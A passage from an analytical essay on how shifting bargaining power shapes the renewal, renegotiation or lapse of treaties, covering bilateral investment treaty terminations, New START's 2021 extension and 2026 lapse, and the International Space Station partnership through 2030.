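The same treaties can be used to test whether a state that gains power then changes their terms. Most of the early ones reflected the wishes of rich countries whose firms invested abroad. They let a foreign investor sue the host government before an international tribunal, and some awards have reached billions of dollars. Developing countries have faced most of the claims and have the most reason to want changes. According to Huikuri and Shim, governments unilaterally terminated 176 of these treaties between 1995 and 2021, and India accounted for 75 of them. South Africa let one lapse, announcing in September 2012 that it would not renew its treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg when the term ended the following March.

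Huikuri (2022), in *Constraints and Incentives in the Investment Regime*, followed 2,623 treaties from 1962 to 2019, with one observation per treaty per year (51,702 in total). For each treaty, Huikuri identified the party that was weaker at signature, mainly by its smaller investments abroad, and measured how far its economy had since caught up with its partner's. Huikuri then estimated the chance that the parties would renegotiate or end the treaty in a given year, comparing each treaty with itself over time to remove the effect of any feature that stayed the same.

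Investor claims against the weaker state raised the chance of renegotiation or termination more when that state had caught up economically with its treaty partner. By 2014, when South Africa ended its treaty with Germany, the ratio of Germany's economy to South Africa's had fallen by about 28 per cent since signature. With a change of that size, each further claim raised the yearly chance by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. For the few states that had caught up dramatically, such as China with Austria or Denmark, the estimate was 0.6 points. When the gap had widened slightly, as between South Korea and Bangladesh, it was 0.04 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

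These effects are small in absolute terms but substantial relative to the usual risk of termination. Comparing the 176 terminations with Huikuri's observations gives roughly one termination for every 300 treaty-years, or about 0.3 per cent a year. Each claim is associated with an increase of 0.2 percentage points, although the two figures cover slightly different periods and Huikuri's outcome also includes renegotiations.

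Catching up had no consistent effect by itself. Consistent with the bargaining models, a state also needed a reason to want change, such as claims from investors. Argentina had faced 62 claims, more than any other country, but had terminated none of its treaties and renegotiated only one. Ecuador denounced many of its treaties between 2008 and 2010 but at first kept the one with the United States, even though investors had used it against Ecuador. In interviews for *Withdrawing from International Regimes* (2021), Huikuri found that officials in Ecuador and Indonesia weighed their outside options when considering such changes.

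The results fit the theory less well when Huikuri separates termination from renegotiation. When the state that was weaker at signature caught up, investors' claims had a stronger effect on unilateral termination, but almost no stronger effect on renegotiation. Renegotiation was more likely when the state that was stronger at signature faced claims itself, grew faster or had a more capable bureaucracy. If states mainly used a better fallback to win concessions, rising states should have obtained more new agreements, but their new power showed most clearly in unilateral terminations.

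One possible reason is that the stronger state doubted the threat until it was too late. Another is that the treaty was worth so little to the rising state that no revision could save it. Most of these treaties also keep protecting existing investments for 10 to 15 years after termination, which makes leaving less abrupt. Wu (2024) argues that termination and renegotiation come from a similar causal process. If so, an analysis that separates them may miss threats that succeeded. The size of an economy is also only a rough guide to how well a government would fare without a particular treaty.

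### When preparation is wasteful

A fixed term lets members renegotiate a treaty as their bargaining power changes, which can persuade a state to sign a treaty it would otherwise refuse or keep one it would otherwise break. Whether this benefit outweighs the waste it encourages depends largely on where the new power comes from. African producers grew more coffee because they wanted to sell it, and India did not expand its economy to escape from investment treaties. Giving such states a chance to renegotiate encourages little waste. The risk of waste is greater when a member can cheaply build an alternative to the treaty mainly for leverage in the talks.

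Most alternatives are also useful outside the talks, because the treaty might lapse. If it lapses, which happens with probability p, Arden keeps all of any unit it has added to its lapse value, and otherwise it gains half a unit at renewal. On average, the extra unit is worth (1 + p)/2 to Arden but only p to the two states together, since Arden's gain at renewal is Belmar's loss. With a 20 per cent chance of lapse, Arden would give up as much as 0.6 units for something worth 0.2 to the two states together.

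The evidence for this kind of waste is weaker than the evidence that stronger parties get better terms. Harstad's results come from a model, and Huikuri's data do not show why economies grew. But the logic is simple enough to concern anyone drafting a treaty whose members could build their own version of what they share.

Preparation also makes the treaty more fragile. In the example where Arden and Belmar both build alternatives, the surplus from renewal falls from 15 million a year to 7 million. If one of them then overestimated its lapse value by 8 million, the treaty would end, whereas before they built the alternatives they could still have found terms to sign.

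## New START: extension in 2021, lapse in 2026

The United States and Russia needed less preparation to do without New START than Arden, which had to build a harbour before it could do without the port treaty. Each country already had spare nuclear warheads in storage and missiles with room for more, so either could begin loading them the day after the treaty lapsed. The value of a lapse to each country therefore depended largely on whether the other also loaded more warheads.

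### The limits and the extension clause

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads deployed on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. It did not limit stored warheads or shorter-range "tactical" weapons, of which Russia has more than the United States.

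To check the numbers, the two countries carried out up to eighteen on-site inspections a year, exchanged data and notified each other of missile launches, as Drennan and Dumbacher explain in *Putin’s Nuclear Offer*. A joint commission met twice a year to discuss compliance disputes.

Article XIV of New START allowed an extension of up to five years, and both governments read it as permitting only one extension. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, the American president could approve the extension without the two-thirds Senate vote that a new treaty requires. Either government could block the extension, because both had to agree to it.

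### What Washington asked for in 2020

Donald Trump's first administration waited more than three years before it began serious talks, then demanded that China join them immediately. China, whose arsenal was far smaller, refused. In August 2020 the administration softened this demand, as Reif and Bugos (2020) reported in *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia*. It now wanted Russia to sign a political framework that would cover every warhead on both sides, strengthen verification and allow China to join later. Russia wanted a five-year extension without conditions.

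The two positions moved closer over the next three months.

| Date in 2020 | American terms | Russian terms |
|---|---|---|
| Before August | China joins the talks at once | Five-year clean extension |
| September | Framework covering all warheads, with new verification | Five-year clean extension, or possibly a shorter one |
| 16 October | One-year extension and a verified freeze on all warheads | Clean extension of at least one year |
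| 20 October | The same | One-year extension and an unverified freeze |

The American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, consistently said that his government could accept lapse. He told the newspaper Kommersant in September that expiry would be no great problem, because the United States would immediately put more warheads on its missiles and bombers. He also believed that the treaty restricted the United States more than Russia. The Oman Observer's *Russia sees minimal chance to extend New START nuke pact* reports his warning that the "price of admission" would go up if Moscow did not accept the American terms before the November election.

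Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called this an ultimatum and professed indifference in return. He told Kommersant that Russia would not accept just any terms to extend the treaty, and that it made little difference whether the two sides failed to agree now or shortly after expiry (Sputnik, 2020). Both men had reason to profess indifference whatever their governments thought.

Russia's offers are better evidence of what it wanted. On 16 October President Vladimir Putin proposed extending the treaty without preconditions for at least a year, "to have an opportunity to conduct substantial negotiations", according to The Moscow Times (2020). Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, called this a non-starter because it did not include a freeze. On 20 October Russia offered the freeze too, although Ryabkov had called that idea unacceptable only days before, as the Russian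 state agency TASS reported. A government indifferent to lapse would have had little reason to make either offer. The American demands had brought out a concession that Russia had been unwilling to make in the summer.

The value of the concession is less clear. Russia offered only a one-year political commitment, on the condition that the United States add no further demands. Stanford FSI's *Hope for Nuclear Arms Control?*, an analysis from that October, called a Russian willingness to negotiate limits on all nuclear weapons a potential breakthrough. But it was uncertain whether Russia would move from a one-year freeze to a binding and verifiable treaty.

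Washington welcomed the offer and said it was ready to meet immediately to complete a "verifiable agreement" (Isachenkov and Lee, 2020). The two sides then disagreed over verification. According to *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election* (Reif and Bugos, 2020), the United States wanted each side to declare its total number of warheads, and eventually wanted monitors to watch the gates of the factories that make them. Ryabkov replied that Russia had already made two concessions, the shorter term and the freeze, and that the United States should now drop its demand for monitoring. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said American inspectors had sat outside Russian military plants in the 1990s and that Russia would not go back to such a system.

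The United States could have accepted the unverified freeze, since the two countries had made political commitments without strict verification before. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had already complained that New START did not cover Russia's growing stock of up to 2,000 tactical warheads, and an unverified freeze would have done little to address that. But holding out for better terms was risky with the presidential election two weeks away.

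### Why Russia could afford to wait

In October 2020 the treaty had more than three months to run, and Joe Biden, the Democratic candidate, had promised to pursue an extension without conditions. Russia could therefore refuse the American terms and wait for the election without letting the treaty lapse.

Suppose a five-year clean extension was worth 10 to Russia and lapse was worth 0. Suppose Russia gave Biden a 60 per cent chance of winning and expected a clean extension if he won, but terms worth only 2 if Trump won. Waiting was then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so Russia should have rejected any American package worth less than that. Billingslea's warning that the United States would demand more later was in effect a threat to make Trump's terms worth less than 2. Even if he had reduced their value to 0, the same as lapse, waiting would still have been worth 6.

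After the election, Russia had even less reason to accept conditions. On 9 November Stephen Biegun, the American deputy secretary of state, said Moscow was deciding whether to sign immediately or see if it could get a better offer after 20 January (Reif and Bugos 2020, *New START Deal to Wait for Biden*). He thought waiting was still something of a gamble, though perhaps less so than before the vote. Lavrov said Russia would wait for the situation to settle.

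### The clean extension of 2021

Biden took office sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire. The next day his administration announced that it would seek the full five-year extension. On 26 January 2021 the American embassy in Moscow sent a note proposing an extension to 5 February 2026, and the Russian Foreign Ministry accepted it the same day. The text, which the U.S. Department of State published as *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021), contains no new limits or conditions. Russian officials had warned that their parliament might need weeks or months, but both chambers approved the extension in less than a day. It entered into force on 3 February, two days before the deadline.

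The American arsenal was the same as a month earlier, but the new government judged a lapse differently. Billingslea had described a lapse as a chance to deploy more warheads, whereas John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman under Biden, said the country needed to keep the treaty's inspections and notifications. The United States now preferred the existing terms to a lapse, so a threat to refuse a clean extension would no longer have been credible, especially from a president who had campaigned on granting one.

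Russia then withdrew its offer of a freeze. Billingslea had predicted in October that Russia's agreement in principle would set a "floor" for later talks, and that Biden would have to rethink his support for an unconditional extension. On 27 January Ryabkov said the freeze had been part of a package with Trump's one-year extension and no longer applied (Reif and Bugos 2021, *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*). Any new talks would start from a different point. Russia had offered the freeze to avoid a lapse. By waiting, it obtained the terms it had wanted all along, and once the danger of a lapse had passed it had no reason to keep the offer open.

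Billingslea complained that a five-year extension gave up all of Washington's leverage. Jim Risch, a senior Republican senator, said Putin now had no incentive to negotiate, and some of Biden's own advisers had reportedly preferred a shorter term. A short extension lets a reluctant party make new demands sooner, as Russia did with the grain deal. But this works only if the other side believes the reluctant party would let the agreement lapse at the next deadline, and the Biden administration had made clear how much it wanted the treaty. Since New START allowed only one extension, a one-year term would also have left both countries without a legal way to renew it in February 2022.

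### A cap that nobody could fully check

The United States got less from the extension than it had hoped. The two countries had stopped on-site inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. In 2022 Washington proposed restarting them, and Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Moscow said it would keep to the three numerical limits until 2026. In June 2023 the United States stopped carrying out its verification duties but promised to stay within the limits.

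CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, a Stanford University analysis, points out that the treaty had no provision for suspending verification. It adds that each side could still use its own satellites to count missile launchers and bombers fairly reliably, but that satellites are much less useful for counting the warheads inside the missiles. In January 2025 the US government assessed that Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads during 2024.

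Arden stopped wanting a clean extension because its alternative improved. In the American case, the treaty also became less valuable, because the United States was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads without being able to tell whether Russia was too. By refusing inspections, Russia had reduced what the United States stood to lose from a lapse, and so weakened its own bargaining position before the next deadline.

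### Letting the treaty lapse in 2026

The governments had already used the one extension the treaty allowed. They could have amended the treaty to allow another, but under Article XV an amendment had to be ratified in the same way as the treaty. In practice, they had to choose between a political promise to keep the limits and no agreement.

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Russia would then decide whether to continue. He added that the arrangement would not be viable if Washington took steps to upset the nuclear balance, such as preparing to put missile interceptors in space. Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, notes that Putin did not ask for a signed agreement or even an American announcement. Putin also did not offer to resume inspections.

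Trump, who had returned to office that January, said in July that New START was not an agreement "you want expiring", and in October that Putin's proposal sounded like a good idea. But in January 2026 he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," and said he would make a better agreement, probably with a couple of other countries (Kimball 2026, *Trump on New START*). The Russian Foreign Ministry said on 4 February that Washington had not formally answered the offer, more than four months after Putin made it.

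The treaty lapsed on 5 February. Trump called it badly negotiated and said it was being "grossly violated" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). He wanted experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead.

In the terms of the bargaining models, Trump had chosen lapse over a one-year promise without verification. He might still have preferred a better Russian promise to lapse. Drennan and Dumbacher had suggested a counteroffer in which Russia would resume data exchanges, confirm that it would not interfere with American satellites and sensors, and return to regular meetings of the joint commission while the two sides discussed a new treaty. CISAC had suggested accepting the one-year offer in return for talks on future limits. Either demand would have been much smaller than factory monitoring, and Russia could have met it without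 China's participation.

The Trump administration made no such counteroffer in public. In 2020 it had told Russia what it wanted in exchange for an extension, and Russia had moved partway towards it. In 2026 it publicly asked only for a new treaty, which could take years to negotiate, and for Chinese participation, which Russia could not provide. A party that can accept lapse will get few concessions unless it asks for something the other side can give before the deadline.

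### Reports of an informal understanding

On the day of the lapse, the news site Axios reported that the United States and Russia were close to a deal to keep observing the treaty's terms, possibly for six months. Officials from both countries were in Abu Dhabi that week for talks on the war in Ukraine. According to Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026), Axios's sources said there was no final agreement yet, and it was unclear whether the governments would put one in writing.

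Two days later, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported "handshake deal" in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Under the deal, neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that officials had discussed the idea. American officials did not confirm it (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*), and later denied any informal agreement.

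On 11 February Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. He expected Washington to stay within them for the foreseeable future. Russia had therefore given the United States much of what Putin had offered in September without receiving any promise in return.

Suppose Washington valued a year of mutual promises at 10. If it promised nothing, it would have 11 if Russia kept to the limits anyway, because it would also be free to add warheads later, but only 4 if Russia started loading warheads. If the probability of Russian restraint was r, refusing to promise was worth 11r + 4(1 − r), which is more than 10 when r is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the weakness of Russia's position. The more Moscow reassured Washington that it would show restraint after a lapse, the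 less reason Washington had to make concessions in return for a promise.

Russia's restraint, which made the lapse comfortable for the United States, still depended on American restraint. If the United States used its new freedom to deploy more warheads, Russia would no longer hold back.

### From the lapse to the Shenzhen summit

The day after the lapse, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said the administration wanted a new agreement that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. He called Russia's numerical lead in tactical weapons an intolerable disadvantage. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage and urged Washington to respond positively to Russia's offer.

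By August 2026, six months after the treaty lapsed, Washington had refused to hold talks on the Russian offer. Kommersant, the Russian newspaper that had interviewed Billingslea and Ryabkov in 2020, summed this up in the headline *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), roughly "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good".

Trump called for three-way arms control talks when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September (The News International, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*, 2026). Peskov said that talks between Russia and the United States should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Moscow also required that any treaty including China include Britain and France. DeCamp found no sign that either the United States or Russia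 had deployed extra warheads or launchers since the lapse.

The signals remained mixed through the autumn. On 20 October Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with Washington, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

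Three days later Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date and announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that their declaration did not set ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, thought the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks, AP reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

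On 20 November Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He added that contacts between the three leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). By early December, ten months after the lapse, the United States had obtained neither a new treaty nor a date for negotiating one.

### Why Washington let the treaty go

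China's growing arsenal gives the United States more reason to value freedom from limits than it had in 2010. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with about 3,700 for the United States and 4,300 for Russia, but it was adding to them quickly. American planners worry about deterring both countries at once. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress recommended preparing to reload some or all of the country's reserve warheads, and DiNanno mentioned this spare capacity the day after the lapse. *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, claimed Washington had given up the treaty because it wanted to use that capacity.

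This may explain why Washington did not want a long extension, but it is a poor reason to refuse a single year. Drennan and Dumbacher estimated that the United States could make only a few changes to its forces in that time, such as reopening missile tubes it had closed on its submarines. Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, argues that another year under the limits would have let the United States prepare for China without facing a rapid Russian build-up. She led the American negotiators of New START, so she is not a neutral judge of it. But there was no visible American build-up by September, which supports her view that the limits were not yet constraining the United States.

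Alleged Russian violations are a better reason to distrust a promise from Putin. Russia had refused inspections, and it had earlier broken a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But a government worried mainly about cheating would probably ask for the data exchanges or inspections that could detect it, which Russia had no legal duty to provide once the treaty lapsed.

Domestic politics may account for more of the difference between the two rounds. Trump's officials criticised New START in his first term and he let it lapse in his second, while Biden extended it within two weeks of taking office. The 2020 threat to let the treaty expire may therefore have been more sincere than it looked, though the 2026 decision does not prove this, because the treaty had lost its inspections by then. Trump's remarks in July and October 2025 show that he did not always want the treaty to lapse. He had said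 at one point that arms control talks with Russia might have to wait until the war in Ukraine ended, so Putin's offer may have become linked to the peace negotiations. The president's changing preferences are the best available explanation for why the offer went unanswered for so long.

### Whether lapse brought a better treaty closer

Trump presented the lapse as a step towards a treaty that would cover more weapons and more countries. New START did have large gaps. It did not limit tactical weapons, and Russia had since developed new delivery systems, such as a nuclear-powered underwater drone, that its negotiators had not planned for. Gottemoeller welcomed the aim of a new treaty but thought the two sides could have worked on it while keeping the old limits. Putin's one-year offer would not have prevented such talks, and he had made it partly to allow time for them.

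Lapse could have brought a better treaty closer if it had put pressure on Russia or China to make concessions. Russia faced limited pressure because the United States had not begun deploying more warheads, and Russia could respond in kind if it did. Russia's demands had also grown. It wanted the talks to cover missile defences as well as British and French weapons. After Shenzhen, Ryabkov said it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing.

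China had even less reason to make concessions to get a replacement. It had benefited from limits on the two larger arsenals without accepting any on its own, so it wanted the United States and Russia to keep them. But it preferred a lapse to a treaty that might hold its arsenal far below theirs. By insisting that China take part, the United States in effect gave China a veto over the successor to a treaty it had never joined. If Russia insisted on including Britain and France as well, the new treaty would need the consent of five governments instead of two.

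The best evidence for Trump's claim is that China joined the Shenzhen promise to discuss nuclear risks, but China's willingness to talk cannot be credited to the lapse, because American and Chinese officials had already held talks on nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023, while New START was in force. A better treaty may still come, since such agreements take years to negotiate. It would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, whereas Trump could have accepted Putin's offer without a Senate vote.

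## The International Space Station: when lapse is costly for everyone

The United States and Russia could each manage without New START as soon as it lapsed, but neither can run the International Space Station (ISS) without the other or safely abandon it. The station weighs about 430 tonnes, orbits roughly 415 km above the Earth and has had people aboard continuously since November 2000. Its partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries participating through the European Space Agency.

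### A treaty with no end date

The station's governing treaty, the *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998), has no fixed term. Article 1 describes the partnership as "long-term", and under Article 24 the partners meet every three years to review it. A partner can withdraw at any time on one year's written notice.

The dates in news reports, such as 2024 and 2030, are when operating commitments end. Each government decides, one period at a time, how long it will pay to run its part of the station. Under Article 15, a partner's financial obligations depend on "the availability of appropriated funds", and it promises only its best efforts to obtain the money. If Russia had never committed itself beyond 2028, it would still have been a party to the treaty in 2029, but nobody could have counted on it to send crews or fuel. The station could therefore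 end because an operating commitment lapsed, even though the treaty itself cannot lapse.

The United States has postponed its planned retirement date for the International Space Station three times. NASA first planned to retire the station in 2015, according to *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024), a report by the agency's inspector general. Congress moved the date to 2020 and then to 2024, and the Biden administration moved it to 2030.

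Each partner can extend its own commitment without the others' signatures, so the treaty gives no partner a formal veto over an extension. The United States and Russia can each block one in practice, because the station needs both of them to operate.

Canada might also have been able to hold out, since the treaty calls its contribution, which includes the station's robotic arm, essential. But Article 28 obliges Canada, if it withdraws, to hand over whatever the United States needs to keep using the Canadian equipment, in return for adequate compensation. That obligation removes most of Canada's power to hold out. The treaty has no such rule for Russia, so if Russia gives notice, the partners need only try to agree on the terms of its departure.

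### What each side would lose

The American segment's solar arrays provide the station's electricity, and the Russian segment provides its main propulsion and keeps it correctly oriented, according to the online publication New Space Economy. Thin air at the station's altitude drags on it, and without regular boosts it would fall within one to two years, depending on solar activity, according to NASA's *International Space Station Deorbit Analysis Summary* (2024). If Russia withdrew, the United States would have the year of notice and perhaps one or two more to find another way to keep the station up.

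The partners could not easily split the station instead. Its designers made the modules as parts of a single system, and most cannot fly on their own. Each partner also owns the parts it supplied, so NASA could not simply take over the Russian ones.

At least one American and one Russian must be aboard the station at all times, because each country's crew operates its own segment and the two segments depend on each other. So in 2022 the two countries began "seat swaps", in which each carries one of the other's astronauts without payment. If an accident grounded one country's spacecraft, the other's would still bring up someone from each side. A docked Russian Soyuz capsule did fail in December 2022, when it lost its coolant, and three crew members who had expected to stay about six months stayed for more than a year.

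If both partners stopped operating the station, it would eventually come down out of control and scatter large pieces of debris over a wide area. Partners are liable under international law for damage their space objects cause, and Article 28 of the treaty preserves that liability after withdrawal unless the partners agree otherwise. A government that withdrew would lose the laboratory and could still have to pay for damage from the debris.

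Lapse values can therefore be negative. Suppose that operating the station is worth 10 a year to the United States and 6 to Russia, while lapse is worth −6 to the United States and −2 to Russia. Nash's solution counts both lapse values in full, so an equal split of the surplus over lapse, 24, would give the United States 6 and Russia 10. Russia would gain 4 over a clean extension because the United States had more to lose from lapse. Under the outside-option principle, Russia would gain nothing by threatening lapse, since it would be giving up 6 for −2. Russia's extensions roughly indicate which prediction is closer.

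### How American dependence changed

Between the last space shuttle flight in 2011 and the first crewed missions of SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Soyuz, and NASA paid Russia for the seats. The United States also relied on Russia to keep the station in orbit and eventually to bring it down. The table shows how this dependence changed.

| What the United States needed | 2011–2020 | Since 2020 | Planned for the final descent |
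|---|---|---|---|
| Crew flights | Soyuz | Crew Dragon, with some seats exchanged on Soyuz | None, since the crew will have left |
| Boosts and orientation | Russia | Mainly Russia | Russia, until the American deorbit vehicle takes over |
| Controlled descent | Russian Progress cargo ships | Progress, until the American vehicle arrives | American vehicle, with Progress as a backup |

Crew Dragon removed Russia's strongest means of pressure two years before Russia might have used it. In 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and stopped selling rocket engines to American companies, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that Americans would have to fly to space on broomsticks. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, replied that Rogozin "spouts off every now and then" but had always worked with NASA (Morris, 2023, *Russia will continue supporting the International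 Space Station until 2028*). NASA still made contingency plans for a Russian departure, including the withdrawal of its own astronauts.

The United States could still become dependent on Russia again for crew transport. In February 2026, Crew Dragon was the only American vehicle certified to carry NASA crews, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. If a fault grounded the capsule, NASA would need Russia's Soyuz again. In September 2026, NASA bought three more Crew Dragon missions for $946 million (Wall, 2026, *NASA awards SpaceX $946 million for 3 more astronaut missions*).

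The deorbit vehicle reduces a different dependence, on Russia's Progress ships to bring the station down. The original plan was for three of them to push the station into an empty part of the Pacific. In August 2021 that plan was in doubt because Washington did not know what Russia intended to do after 2024 (Brinkmann 2021, *NASA mulls how to dispose of International Space Station*). NASA later concluded that Progress ships could not control the descent well enough. In June 2024 it gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million, excluding launch, for a vehicle that could.

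Russia still has a large part in the new plan. Its segment will help lower the station's orbit from 2028, the American vehicle will arrive in mid-2029, and the final burn will follow in late 2030 or early 2031. If the vehicle fails, the backup is to use two Progress ships and the Russian segment's engines. This backup depends on Russia having enough fuel in the segment's tanks by 2028. The vehicle might be late. NASA OIG called its schedule of five and a half years unrealistic, since major NASA spaceflight programmes have taken eight and a half years on average from contract to first flight.

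The United States made lapse less dangerous for itself by paying for the vehicle. The money would not be wasted even if every partner renewed, because the station has to come down eventually. Arden's private quay, by contrast, earned nothing while the port treaty continued. The two agencies also reduced the danger of a sudden end in July 2024, when they agreed who would do what if they had to bring the station down in an emergency. Earlier plans had left this partly open.

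### Russia's extensions

Russia has extended its commitment later than the United States each time, but not always later than the other partners.

| Operating date | United States | Russia | Other partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Before February 2015 | February 2015 | After Russia |
| 2028 | Already committed to 2030 | April 2023 | Already committed to 2030 |
| 2030 | Announced in 2021 | July 2026 | Europe and Japan in 2022, Canada in 2023 |

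When Russia backed the 2024 date, it also said it planned to attach new modules to the ISS and detach them around 2024 to form its own station (Davis, 2015, *Russia Moves to Support ISS through 2024, Create New Space Station*). Technical problems had already delayed the first of those modules.

In 2022 Russia's position seemed to harden. Rogozin threatened to end cooperation as Western sanctions took effect. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia had decided to leave the ISS after 2024 and would start building its own station by then. He gave no departure date, and his remark was not the written notice the treaty requires. Nine months later Russia committed to staying in the ISS program through 2028.

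The next extension followed a change of leadership at Roscosmos. In summer 2025 its new head, Dmitry Bakanov, went to Texas to meet Sean Duffy, NASA's acting administrator. They agreed to operate the station until 2028 and to work on bringing it down by 2030, according to The Moscow Times. By April 2026 Bakanov was discussing operations until 2030.

On 14 July 2026, Russian media reported that Bakanov and Jared Isaacman, Duffy's successor, had agreed at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan to operate the station through 2030 and to continue the seat swaps until the end. NASA confirmed Bakanov's account, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

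### A fallback attached to the ISS

Russia's planned station has slipped by at least four years. In 2015 Russia expected to form it around 2024. According to Interfax's *Развертывание первого этапа Российской орбитальной станции запланировано на 2028-32 гг* (2026), the government planned in October 2026 to launch the first three modules between 2028 and 2030 and the base module in 2032. Bakanov said that month that work on the first module was under way.

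Russia's new station will also depend on the ISS. In December 2025 Russia announced that the station would use the same orbital inclination as the ISS (TASS, 2026). In August 2026 RIA Novosti reported that the new modules would stay attached to the Russian segment until the ISS had begun its descent, and would then separate at an altitude of about 300 km.

Russia is in the position Arden would be in if it were building its new harbour from inside the shared port and needed that port to stay open until the work was finished. If the ISS ended early, Russia would lose both the present station and the place where it plans to assemble the next one. An incomplete fallback may therefore do little for Russia's leverage, and could even make Russia more anxious to avoid lapse.

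The treaty may also give Washington some influence over the new station. Under Article 14, a partner that adds capability beyond what the treaty's annex lists must notify the others and reach an agreement with the United States. But the annex describes Russia's contribution broadly, as "service and other modules" and research modules, so Russia could argue that it already covers the new modules.

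The extension to 2030 looks useful to Russia itself because it covers the years in which the first three modules of its new station are due to arrive. TASS reported that Bakanov had stressed the importance of timing the end of the ISS to match the start of the new station. In October, however, he presented the extension as a way of accommodating the Americans and said it would not affect the Russian schedule (Vesti 2026, *РКК "Энергия" приступила к созданию модуля Российской орбитальной станции*). Both may be true, but a government that wanted to extend anyway has an obvious reason to describe the extension as a favour.

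### What Russia obtained

The clearest exchange in the July 2026 agreement is the seat swap. Russia carries American astronauts and the United States carries Russian ones, without payment, which gives each country access to a second spacecraft. The two agencies also agreed to coordinate their satellites to avoid collisions, which Bakanov said NASA had requested. The reported terms include no payment for the extension and no relief from sanctions.

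NASA has paid Russia for services, and the main example is Soyuz seats before 2020. Russia could charge for the seats because it had the only spacecraft available, so it did not have to threaten to let its commitment lapse. In 2024 NASA was also negotiating agreements to fund Russian propellant deliveries through 2028, along with its own contributions in return. Uncertainty about Russia's plans may have improved Russia's terms in those talks, but the published descriptions do not link the two.

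The treaty encourages this kind of trade. Article 15 calls for minimal payments between the partners and allows barter, and Article 9 allows them to barter or sell their allotted use of the station. A partner that thinks it pays too much can therefore seek a better deal on individual services without putting the whole station at risk.

Two visits took place alongside the extensions, but there is no evidence that they were part of the bargain. Isaacman was the first NASA administrator to attend a launch at Baikonur since 2018, and Bakanov's 2025 trip to Texas was the first visit to the United States by a head of Roscosmos since 2018. Such visits are probably of some value to Roscosmos, which has lost many of its Western partners. But they also had an ordinary purpose, since each took place around the launch of a crew that included an astronaut from the visitor's agency.

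The United States could have attached a demand of its own to an extension. Since 2019, air has been leaking from the PrK, a tunnel that connects Russia's Zvezda module to a docking port. In November 2021, NASA's Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA identify and reduce the risks from the leaks before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA only partly agreed, and the White House announced the extension to 2030 that year.

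The leaks grew worse. In 2024 NASA raised them to the highest level in its risk system, but it could not agree with Roscosmos on the leak rate at which the crew should permanently close off the module. That September, American and Russian experts disagreed about the cause and the danger, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission* (2025). NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they returned. In June five of the seven people aboard sheltered in a Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for major repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead.

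NASA said Isaacman and Bakanov discussed "a PrK resolution" in July, but did not say what it would be. In late October, Bakanov said Russia would not mothball Zvezda and work there would continue as before, according to RIA Novosti.

Each government therefore extended without getting something it wanted from the other. The United States did not make its extension conditional on a repair, and Russia did not get sanctions relief. This is what one would expect if each side knew that the other would lose heavily from a lapse and that its own threat to give up the station would be hard to believe.

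### A failed threat or an ordinary delay

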